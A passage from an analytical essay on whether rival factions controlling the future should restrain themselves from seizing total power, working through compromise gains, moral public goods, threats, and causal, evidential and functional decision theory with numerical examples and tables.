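Tomasik's main example shows where a gain of 0.2 might come from. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, suffering included, and animal welfarists want to prevent the suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values total control at 100 and losing at 0, and has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50. But the ecologists care more about big, majestic animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could eliminate 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least and keeping some of everything. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60. The figure is illustrative, but compromises can generally produce such gains because each side gives up what it cares about least.

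Factions can also trade resources that they value differently. One might need stars for energy while the other needs planets for metal. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that some groups might care especially about our own solar system, or about having resources soon, while others don't mind where or when they get them. For example, if most people wanted a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, no matter where, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each would get nearly everything it wanted, which would put *g* close to 1.

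Gains are harder to find when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. The two sides would need what Forethought calls a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both sets of values well. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society that is both very blissful and very wise. But if each side's ideal depends on exact details, any mixture will probably be poor by both standards.

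Similar values do not guarantee an easy compromise either. Two religious groups may worship different gods, and no single act can worship both, but either group could probably strike a good bargain with someone who mainly cares about the environment. The religious faction in the example might therefore gain more from a deal with its secular rival than from one with a neighbouring sect. That is a problem for the argument from correlation, because the neighbouring sect is the rival most likely to reason as the faction does.

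The extreme case is a faction with a single narrow goal that its rival's goal excludes. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If neither is averse to risk, each is indifferent between a guaranteed share of the resources and the same probability of winning them all. They gain nothing from compromise itself, so the only reason for restraint is to avoid the damage from conflict. If a fight would destroy 30% of the future, restraint is worthwhile only if a match is at least 87% likely. For a quick, clean fight that would destroy only 5%, the threshold is nearly 98%. Compromise could still produce a gain if someone invented a product that served both goals, such as a staple that holds a paperclip inside it.

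Even where gains exist, *g* depends on how the factions divide them. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem and argues against settling it implicitly by putting everyone's values on a common scale. He suggests that separate parties might converge on Nash's solution, the deal with the largest product of the parties' payoffs, counted here as gains over having no deal. With several parties, a subset can sometimes do better by breaking away from that deal, so a faction with more than one rival should count only on the part of the gain that no such subset could take from it.

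Some people also refuse to trade what they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering money for a sacred value tends to make people more opposed to a deal, although they are more willing to concede one sacred value for another. The religious faction might reject any amount of territory in exchange for allowing blasphemy, but accept a guarantee that the secular faction will never interfere with its schools. For factions like these, *g* will be overestimated if everything is assumed to be tradable.

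### Goods that every faction values a little

Factions with linear values can sometimes do much better by cooperating on something they all want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls something a "moral public good" if many people want it for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. People who care about it benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it.

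In the essay's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. They care a thousand times as much about their own simulations as about the same quantity of flourishing, and hardly at all about anybody else's simulations. Left alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of flourishing, each worth a thousandth as much to them. The result is a thousand times better by each person's own values. In an ordinary trade between two people with linear values, by contrast, neither can more than double what they started with.

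Two factions gain much less from this than a million people do. If both devote everything to a shared good, each gets a whole future of it instead of half a future of its own favourite. They gain only if the shared good is worth more than half as much as the favourite. If it is worth 60% as much, *g* is 0.2. A religious and a secular faction may agree that it is good for people to be healthy and free from want, but the religious faction might still think a world of fellow believers several times better, and the secular faction might think the same of a world of free thinkers. With ten equal factions, a shared good only needs to be worth more than a tenth as much as each one's favourite.

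The thousandfold gain is relative to keeping one's own galaxy, and seizing all million galaxies for one's own simulations would be a thousand times better again. How much correlation restraint needs depends on whether anyone could plausibly be the only one to try. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing, and one person's rivals will either all choose as that person does or all choose the opposite. Restraint is then the better choice only if the rivals are at least 99.9% likely to choose the same way. If the alternative to matching is instead that each rival tosses a coin, a correlation of about 0.002 is enough, because about half a million coin-tossers would try to seize everything. Restraint would then achieve nothing, but joining in would offer only about one chance in 500,000 of winning. Having many contenders strengthens the case for restraint mainly by making it implausible that only one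 would try.

In practice, a million owners would find it hard to organise the switch. Each would prefer to keep their own simulations while the others supported the flourishing civilisations. Forethought observes that governments have historically overcome this problem by compelling people to contribute, and it found voluntary contracts surprisingly difficult to design, even assuming that advanced AI makes bargaining easy. People might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good so that they could decline to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. Correlation would weaken the temptation to free-ride just as it weakens the temptation to seize power, because anyone who withheld their galaxy would have to expect similar people to withhold theirs.

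The conclusion also depends on people's values. If they have nothing in common, there is no shared good to fund. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their wealth to such causes, much as people do today, and would not give more if each dollar did more good. Others may gain more by cooperating with a narrower group. In the essay's example, a nationalist who cares a hundred times as much about the nation as about a universal good does better by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Religious believers might likewise pool their resources and exclude the secular faction, which could strengthen one side for a fight instead of making restraint more valuable.

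### Damage and threats

Avoiding the damage from conflict is as strong a reason for restraint as the gain from compromise, and it applies even to factions with nothing to trade. Tomasik gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a hundred females. They could take fifty each and avoid the injuries. He also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who similarly argues that if two states knew everything relevant, they should always prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning over war.

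Fights happen anyway, and one possible reason is that the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose each of two equal factions believes it has a 70% chance. With a gain of 0.2 and damage of 0.3, each values a mutual attempt to seize power at 0.49, when it is really worth 0.35. The match each thinks it needs rises from 80% to 90%. A faction that finds restraint unattractive should check whether it has overestimated its chance of winning.

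A fight could also be so destructive that each faction would rather live under the other's rule than fight for control. P is then below S, and the game is chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a mutual attempt to seize power scores −50 and the other scores stay the same. The threshold falls to 0.45, so restraint is better even if the rival is slightly more likely to make the opposite choice than the same one. If a takeover would be quick and bloodless even when contested, *d* is near zero, and a faction that expects this loses much of its reason to hold back.

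Threats weaken the case for restraint because they make compromise less valuable. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that a group that can bargain can also extort. If Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Factions that refuse to make threats could lose most of their share to extortion, even if nobody carries out a threat. A few executed threats could outweigh a lot of good if terrible things take fewer resources to create than good things, or if the faction dislikes the terrible things more than it values the good ones. Forethought says that it has not investigated the problem in depth and that there is little public research on it.

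Two factions can both refrain from seizing control and still threaten each other, so each must count this risk when it scores mutual restraint. If the risk lowers a faction's score from 60 to 45, the chance of matching choices needed to justify restraint rises from 69% to 78%. If the score falls below 20, mutual restraint is worse than a fight, and no correlation could justify it. The factions could add a ban on such threats to their rule, and each could accept the ban if the other proposed it. But Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. A faction that expects its rival to practise extortion under the compromise therefore has a reason to seize power even if it is sure they will choose alike.

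## What each decision theory tells the faction to do

The thresholds so far assume that the faction may treat its own choice as changing the chance that its rival holds back. Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone should choose that way. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate the disagreement with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

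Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing she does can affect her twin, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her twin had too, so she cooperates.

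Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Her twin is following the same reasoning, so she treats her choice as settling both. If both cooperate, each gets a million dollars, and if both defect, each gets a thousand. She therefore cooperates, as she would under EDT, but for a different reason.

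### The same sum with different probabilities

All three theories score an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They differ over which probability to use. Write U(*o*) for the value of an outcome *o*, and *D* for the output of the faction's decision procedure. The score of an act *a* is then:

- **CDT:** Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) U(*o*). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means changing the act and whatever the act causes, while leaving everything else as it was.
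- **EDT:** Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*). This uses the probability that the faction would give each outcome if it learned that it had done *a*.
- **FDT:** Σ P(*o* | do(*D* = *a*)) U(*o*). The faction supposes that its procedure has the output *a*, and changes everything that depends on that output. This includes the rival's choice if the rival runs the same procedure.

Suppose the correlation between the two factions is 0.6 and the base rate of restraint is 0.5. The rival then has an 80% chance of holding back if the faction does, and a 20% chance if the faction seizes power. Suppose also that the faction has no idea yet what it will do, so it puts the overall chance that its rival holds back at 50%.

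Under CDT, the faction uses that 50% for both options. Restraint scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35, and seizure scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Seizure scores higher for any estimate of the rival, because its advantage is 10 + 30*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival holds back. The correlation is evidence about what the rival will do, but under CDT it gives the faction no reason to hold back.

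Under EDT, the faction uses the 80% for restraint and the 20% for seizure. Restraint scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 and seizure scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, so the faction chooses restraint.

Under FDT, the answer depends on where the correlation comes from. If all of it comes from the two factions running the same reasoning, the scores are the same as under EDT. But suppose half of it comes from a rumour that has alarmed both factions. Changing the output of the faction's reasoning wouldn't change the rumour, so only the other half, a correlation of 0.3, counts. The rival's chance of holding back is then 65% if the faction holds back and 35% if it seizes, and seizing scores higher.

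| Theory | Chance the rival holds back (if the faction holds back / if it seizes) | Restraint | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50% / 50% | 35 | 60 |
| EDT | 80% / 20% | 50 | 36 |
| FDT, correlation all from shared reasoning | 80% / 20% | 50 | 36 |
| FDT, half from shared reasoning | 65% / 35% | 42.5 | 48 |

### The case for seizing

Suppose the faction has a loyal spy in its rival's headquarters who knows what the rival has decided but cannot get a message out. The spy hopes the faction will seize power, because seizing scores higher whatever the rival has decided. The faction can work this out without hearing from the spy, so a causal theorist will ask why it should ignore advice that a better-informed friend would certainly give.

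Other cases show that correlations can mislead. In a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. If a smoker quits, that is good news about whether she has the lesion, but it doesn't change whether she has it. On a simple version of EDT, she should quit anyway. Philosophers since Allan Gibbard and William Harper have pointed out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. A faction that holds back because restraint would be good news about its rival seems to make the same mistake as the smoker who quits.

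Evidentialists can reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a craving that the smoker can feel, the craving is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. But this reply doesn't support restraint, because a faction that can feel itself leaning towards seizing power already has evidence that its rival will do the same, and acting on the inclination may add none. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of EDT that permits smoking on these grounds also permits taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

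They think the smoking case is badly confused, since it needs someone who doesn't know her own desires, and they prefer one about blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. She pays under EDT, since paying would prove that the house is clean. But paying does nothing about termites, and she would still pay under EDT if she knew her own mind perfectly. She refuses under both CDT and FDT. So even defenders of cooperation with a twin can agree that some correlations give no reason to act, and the faction has to ask whether its correlation with its rival is more like the one between twins or the one between the payment and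 the termites.

Two factions that follow CDT end up with 20 each, while two that hold back get 60 each. If CDT is the correct theory, why do its followers do worse? The causal theorist answers that they had worse options. A faction whose rival was going to seize could get 20 by seizing or 10 by holding back, so it chose the better option. The faction that got 60 could have had 100 by seizing, since its rival was going to hold back. It ended up better off because of its rival's choice, even though it gave up 40 points by holding back. The philosopher James Joyce similarly defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by arguing that the predictor rewards irrationality.

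Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor pays people according to what they will do, however they arrive at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They accept that someone could design a different problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They also deny that the argument from dominance (that seizing is better whatever the rival does) is neutral, because it assumes that the faction's choice can change while the rival's stays the same. For a twin, they think, this is like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. The comparison is weaker for a rival that only sometimes reasons as the faction does, because the two choices can then differ.

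CDT also has problems. In an old story, a man learns that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. CDT always favours the city he doesn't expect to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares add an option to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him an even chance of a life worth $1,000,000. If he follows CDT, he declines, because he evaluates his options as though he already had at least that chance.

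The factions in the running example avoid this instability because seizing power is better under CDT whatever a faction expects itself to do. The instability returns if a fight would be so destructive that a mutual attempt scores −50. Seizing is then better under CDT only if the rival has more than a 60% chance of holding back. A faction sure that it will hold back puts that chance at 80% and so prefers to seize, while a faction sure that it will seize puts it at 20% and so prefers to hold back. CDT's recommendation is therefore clearest when the danger from a fight is moderate, and it becomes unstable when a fight would be catastrophic.

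### Binding oneself beforehand

A faction that follows CDT can still want to limit its own options, if it does so early enough to affect what its rival does. An enforceable treaty would give each faction 60 instead of 20. A one-sided commitment is less useful, because if the faction publicly destroys its means of seizing power, a rival that also follows CDT will take the 100. A secret vow is worse still, because it cannot influence the rival unless the rival can detect it.

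Yudkowsky and Soares use such commitments to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking case. Suppose a follower of CDT could bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, or to give up smoking before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first offer, because it makes the million more likely, and turn down the second. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions. They also find it suspicious that followers of CDT would want to stop using it for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that rationality can be inconsistent over time.

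The moral philosopher William MacAskill thinks the inconsistency disappears once we assess acts separately from the people who perform them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), he suggests using CDT for both assessments. Defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because others can often recognize cooperators and give them more opportunities to cooperate. This advantage depends on reputation or further rounds, so it matters much less to a faction that decides once, in secret, with permanent control at stake.

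In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agents care about. He describes a woman and her clone who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. If the woman cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing and sometimes much better, whatever she believes about the clone.

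The same change would work for the factions if their scores were comparable. A faction that gave its rival's score at least 80% of the weight of its own would never do worse by holding back. At a lower weight, it would still do better to seize power when its rival held back (at 50%, seizing scores 105 and restraint 90). Few factions with opposed values could meet this condition, and the argument from correlation is meant for factions that care only about their own scores.

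### Objections to FDT

FDT requires a faction to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. But a decision procedure works like a calculation, so if it outputs "hold back", it could not have output anything else for the same problem. Supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so supposing that the procedure outputs "seize" would imply both that the rival seizes and that the rival holds back. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. That shows people can reason this way without a theory, but a faction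 whose intuitions fail still has no agreed method.

Even with such a method, the faction would need to know which other processes depend on its own. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two machines are doing the same sums if a missing minus sign means "negative" in that country, but different ones if the sign means what it does here. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which is true, and that FDT therefore has no definite implications even when a predictor simulates you.

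The blogger Bentham's Bulldog pressed the point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He understands what it means to think a similar twin is more likely to cooperate if he does, but he doesn't see how there could be a fact, beyond those probabilities, about how the twin's procedure would differ if his own did. This objection matters more for the factions than for most of the puzzles in this debate, because exact copies plainly run the same procedure, while a religious faction and a secular one at best run overlapping procedures.

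*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives up on defining when two procedures are the same. It proposes that an agent start from CDT and look for a match between its own decision process and some part of the world, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or feeding both processes many different inputs to try to make them diverge. A partial match can be enough. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but have little else in common. The agent weights what it would gain from acting on the match by the probability that the match is real. If it finds nothing useful, it follows CDT.

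For the factions, this recipe looks much like the earlier model, with the correlation as the chance that the match is real. But the result depends on what restraint is compared with. If the faction expects 60 from seizing, because it gives its rival even odds of holding back, then restraint at 50 loses. If it counts the rival's likely seizure as part of the outcome of following CDT, then following CDT is worth 36 and restraint wins. The essay compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection when it discusses a copy, which suggests the second reading. Either way, the faction needs evidence of a match to justify restraint, and should seize if it cannot verify one.

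Another objection is that FDT treats equally reliable correlations differently. Bentham's Bulldog compares two predictors in Newcomb's problem. One checks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes 99.9% of the time, and the other runs a simulation of you. He stipulates that the two always make the same prediction. On his reading of FDT, you should take both boxes with the gene predictor and one box with the simulation, which he finds absurd. In the running example, FDT would likewise favour restraint if the correlation of 0.6 came from shared reasoning and seizure if it came from a shared temperament.

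The pragmatic essay accepts that the answer switches, and argues that it does so because the agent at some point becomes able to affect the prediction by deciding differently. Causal theorists should not find such a switch strange in itself, since they think the distinction between causes and symptoms matters, but it is hard to tell where the switch occurs with a real rival.

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which it seems to recommend suicide. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there after predicting that you would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box because, if your decision procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a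 bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better outcome when you know exactly what each option will bring.

Abram Demski replied to the critique that its case leaves out how people come to face it. Among everyone who might have faced those boxes, almost all who are disposed to go left save $100 and never see a bomb. Updateless decision theory (UDT) uses this standard, under which people follow the policy that looked best before they learned their own position. The pragmatic essay compares this to a company's policy of refusing to pay ransoms. Refusing will occasionally be disastrous, but criminals seldom attack a company that they expect to refuse.

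MacAskill's requirement applies to the bomb case but not to two factions that choose at the same moment without seeing each other's choice. Each faction knows that holding back scores at least 10 points less than seizing, whatever its rival has chosen. But because it doesn't know what the rival has chosen, it doesn't know the exact outcome of either option. The objection becomes relevant if a faction learns what its rival has done, or that its rival can't act. Someone could consistently reject FDT because of the bomb and still favour restraint in the running example, since an agent following EDT takes the right box and also cooperates with a twin.

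Defenders of FDT often argue that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we count. Someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying a small sum than by accepting ruin, although people known never to pay are blackmailed less often. He also describes a case in which FDT makes its followers miserable. A man knows that having children would ruin his life, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, even though his choice can't affect whether he was born.

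Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Much of the work on FDT first appeared on the online forum LessWrong. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) argues that causal theorists and FDT's supporters are answering different questions. It quotes Christiano, who attributes much of the dispute to how people use words such as "right". Causal theorists ask which act is best now, while FDT's supporters ask which way of deciding is best to have. A faction with time to prepare can ask both. If it is still free to seize power when the moment comes, the two questions can have different answers, and someone has to decide which answer to act on.

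### When the faction is unsure which theory is right

Few factions should be certain which decision theory is correct. Most decision theorists who take a side favour CDT, but a substantial minority do not. One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply each theory's score for an act by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. In the running example, restraint scores 14 points higher than seizure under EDT (50 against 36), and seizure scores 25 points higher than restraint under CDT (60 against 35). A faction with credence *w* in EDT and the rest in CDT should then hold back if 14*w* is greater than 25(1 − *w*), which is true when *w* is above about 64%.

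To simplify the calculation, a faction unsure about decision theory can multiply the correlation by its credence in EDT and compare the product with the earlier correlation threshold, which was 0.385 for a base rate of 0.5.

| Correlation | Margin for restraint under EDT | Credence in EDT needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 27 | 48% |
| 1 | 40 | 38% |

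A faction with less than 38% credence in EDT should therefore seize even if its rival is certain to match it. Credence in FDT also counts, but only for the part of the correlation that comes from shared reasoning. Suppose the faction gives CDT 40%, EDT 30% and FDT 30%, and the correlation is 0.8. If all of the correlation comes from shared reasoning, the total is 0.48 and the faction should hold back. If only half does, the total is 0.36 and the faction should seize.

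These figures assume that the faction is equally likely to seize power or hold back. If it is convinced that it will seize, it should expect its rival to seize too, and CDT's margin for seizing shrinks from 25 to 16. Restraint then needs only 53% credence in EDT. If the faction is convinced that it will hold back, the margin grows to 34 and the required credence rises to 71%. The weighted sum thus shifts toward whichever option the faction doesn't expect to choose, so a faction whose credence is between 53% and 71% may find that its answer keeps changing.

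*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for hedging between decision theories in this way. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent one holds a stick of gum. Even someone who leans towards CDT may feel that it would be reckless to risk so many lives for gum. It also seems sensible to pay $5 for a book that would settle the debate before you choose, but if you considered only one of the theories, you could save the $5 by acting on it immediately.

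The alternative to hedging is to follow the theory you think is most likely, a view known as My Favourite Theory. The faction with 40% credence in CDT and 30% in each of the others would then seize power, even though it thinks CDT is probably wrong. But MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a problem with hedging. If uncertainty about decision theories should affect what you do, so should uncertainty about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. They leave open whether people should hedge and ask what follows if so.

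Hedging between decision theories also requires measuring the stakes under each on a common scale. Comparing stakes across moral theories is hard, because they may value different things. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, since they use different probabilities but can share one set of values. The faction can therefore compare EDT's 14 points directly with CDT's 25.

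"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if CDT seems much more likely to be correct. In its main example, you can take a dose of a cure that saves one life, or leave it behind. Either way you also get a second box, which contains ten more doses only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that you would leave the first dose. EDT favours leaving it by 8.8 lives, and CDT favours taking it by one. If you have only 1% credence in EDT, weighting these stakes by credence still favours taking the dose. But in a very large universe, many similar people may face similar choices, and your choice is evidence about theirs. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. If leaving the dose made each of these people one percentage point more likely to do the same, more than 1,025 of them would be enough to reverse the decision.

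This argument does little to support restraint when there are only two factions. The table of scores already accounts for everything the rival's choice means to the faction, and there are no other factions to raise the stakes. In the running example, the stakes are also higher under CDT than under EDT, so hedging favours seizure, and even a faction with 60% credence in EDT should seize power.

The wager also assumes that you care about what the correlated people achieve, but rival factions mostly don't care about each other's success. MacAskill and colleagues describe an "evil twin" who makes the same choice as you but gives his money to a charity that undoes half of your good work. The twin halves the stakes under EDT but doesn't change them under CDT.

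The wager would apply again only if the faction believed in distant counterparts that share its values and face rivals of their own, and cared how they fare. A single counterpart with equally large stakes that was certain to match the faction's choice would raise EDT's margin from 14 to 28 and lower the credence in EDT needed from 64% to 47%.

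## What makes one faction's decision depend on another's

A faction using EDT may count its whole correlation with its rival, while one using FDT may count only the part that comes from shared reasoning. Either way, the faction needs to know why the two tend to choose alike, and "they reason alike" can mean four different things.

| What the factions share | Example | Does it count under EDT? | Does it count under FDT? |
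|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | Both hold back this year, one because its scripture forbids war in a holy year and the other because it is short of fuel | No | No |
| A temperament | Both are cautious by habit | Until the faction knows its own temperament | No |
| Considerations | Both have read the same report on how destructive a fight would be | Until the faction knows how the report has affected it | Only if both also weigh the report in the same way |
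| A procedure | Both get from the facts to a decision by the same steps | Until the faction knows where the steps lead | Yes |

One faction's choice depends on its rival's only when both use the same decision procedure, so that if the reasoning led one to choose differently, the other would too. Hofstadter's superrational players also rely on this dependence, as do most supporters of UDT. Factions that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning agree only by coincidence. For example, if the fuel arrived, the secular faction might seize power whatever its rival was doing.

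A shared temperament can make choices predictable without any shared reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor does better than chance without following anyone's reasoning, so MacAskill concludes that FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

Shared considerations can lead factions to opposite choices, since news of a decisive weapon might tempt one and frighten the other. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) applies EDT to problems such as voting, where many contributions matter together but one alone often makes no difference. A candidate's tax plans might bring out equal numbers of supporters and opponents, so a supporter's decision to vote is no evidence that the candidate will win. Rival factions are better placed than these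 voters, because a faction that holds back wants its rival to do the same.

### How self-knowledge can remove a correlation

Suppose rival factions share a temperament because they developed under the same conditions. In half of all pairs both factions are cautious, and in the other half both are bold. A cautious faction holds back 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time. Apart from their shared temperament, rivals decide independently.

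Both factions hold back in 64% of cautious pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of bold pairs, which averages to 34% of all pairs. Each faction holds back half the time overall. So when a faction holds back, the chance that its rival does too is 0.34/0.5, or 68%. When a faction seizes power, the chance that its rival holds back is 32%. The correlation is the difference between these two chances, 0.36.

A faction that knows it is cautious can infer that its rival is cautious too, and will hold back 80% of the time whatever the faction does. If the faction knows it is bold, it can infer that its rival will hold back 20% of the time. In both cases, the correlation between their choices is zero. Philosophers say that the temperament "screens off" the faction's choice, because someone who knows the temperament learns nothing more about the rival from the choice.

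| What the faction knows about itself | Chance the rival holds back (if the faction holds back / if it seizes) | Restraint | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% / 32% | 44 | 45.6 |
| It is cautious | 80% / 80% | 50 | 84 |
| It is bold | 20% / 20% | 20 | 36 |

With the usual scores, a correlation of 0.36 is already slightly too low to justify restraint. But suppose the faction values mutual restraint at 70. Before it knows its temperament, restraint scores 50.8, and under EDT it should hold back. Once it learns its temperament, it should seize power, whichever temperament it has. It can therefore predict in advance that learning its temperament will change its decision.

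Most factions know something about their own temperament. One that has held back in three earlier crises can be more than 98% sure that it is cautious, and the correlation between its decision and a rival's is then only 0.03. A faction with a long history should therefore give little weight to the fact that restrained factions tend to have restrained rivals.

### The last step of deliberation

The tickle defence relies on screening off, and the smoker's craving in it corresponds to the temperament here. Huttegger (2023) describes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* how some evidentialists have used this defence to bring EDT's recommendations closer to CDT's.

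The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a signal like the craving. A hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows her beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about that cause the choice could provide. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, applied a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. By the end of deliberation, a prisoner knows which option he prefers, and he can infer nearly as much about the other prisoner from this preference as from his own act. On this view, a faction that knows its own beliefs and preferences should seize power under EDT as well as under CDT.

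Brian Skyrms, who devised the smoking problem, showed that deliberation might never get that far. In his model, an agent becomes more inclined towards whichever option currently scores higher, and the correlation fades as the agent becomes sure of either option. In the running example, let *x* be the faction's chance of holding back and let the correlation be 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when the faction is evenly undecided and zero when it is certain. Suppose the faction also expects its rival to be as likely overall to hold back as it is.

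While the faction is evenly undecided, restraint scores 27 points higher than seizing power, so the faction starts to lean toward restraint. As it does, its choice becomes weaker evidence about its rival. When its chance of holding back reaches about 82%, the two options score the same and the faction stays there, still undecided. A faction that starts with less than about an 8% chance of holding back becomes certain to seize power.

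Huttegger objects that Skyrms ties the fading of the correlation too closely to certainty, since an agent can learn about its inclinations while still undecided. In Huttegger's own model of Newcomb's problem, the correlation fades completely, and the agent then takes both boxes almost regardless of where it started. The same process would lead a faction in the running example to seize power.

But a faction may have to finish its reasoning to learn everything that its choice would reveal. In Hofstadter's division problem, a person can know the figures and their own habits of working without yet knowing the answer. Similarly, two factions might know that they are both cautious and have read the same reports, but not yet know whether they will find the argument for restraint convincing.

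Suppose there is a 50% chance that both factions settle the question by the same last step, and that otherwise they decide independently. For a faction that knows it is cautious, the rival has a 90% chance of holding back if the faction holds back and a 40% chance if the faction seizes power. Restraint then scores 55 and seizure 52. For a faction that knows it is bold, the chances are 60% and 10%, and restraint scores 40 and seizure 28. Knowing its own temperament removes the correlation due to temperament but leaves a correlation of 0.5 from the shared step.

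Jeffrey could reply that the faction can stop just before it acts, notice that it has decided to hold back, and conclude that its rival has probably decided the same. It could then switch to seizing power without this being evidence that the rival will seize too. This works only if the rival doesn't make the same switch. If the rival reasons the same way at this point too, then whether to switch is the real final decision, and that is the decision the two factions share. The defence of restraint therefore requires the factions to respond similarly to second thoughts, as well as to approach the problem similarly at first.

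### What a faction can learn about its rival

Learning more about a rival can weaken or strengthen the evidence that a faction's own choice provides about what the rival will do. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses voters who have seen the polls, whose own choices might seem to tell them less as a result. It replies that further information can also strengthen a correlation. A voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election, or that other people weigh the same factors as she does. Similarly, a faction might find records of past crises showing that its rival's leaders reason much as it does. But if it stole an order showing that the rival had already decided, its own choice would provide no further evidence.

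In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out when evidence about correlations is worth paying for. In one example, two people can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A test will reveal whether the correlation between them is 0.5 or 0.1, and sending the money is worthwhile only if the correlation is more than a third. If the two results are equally likely, sending the money without taking the test loses 10 cents on average. Taking the test and sending the money only if the correlation is 0.5 gains 25 cents on average, minus the cost of the test. In symmetrical cases like this, followers of EDT will always buy the evidence if it is cheap enough.

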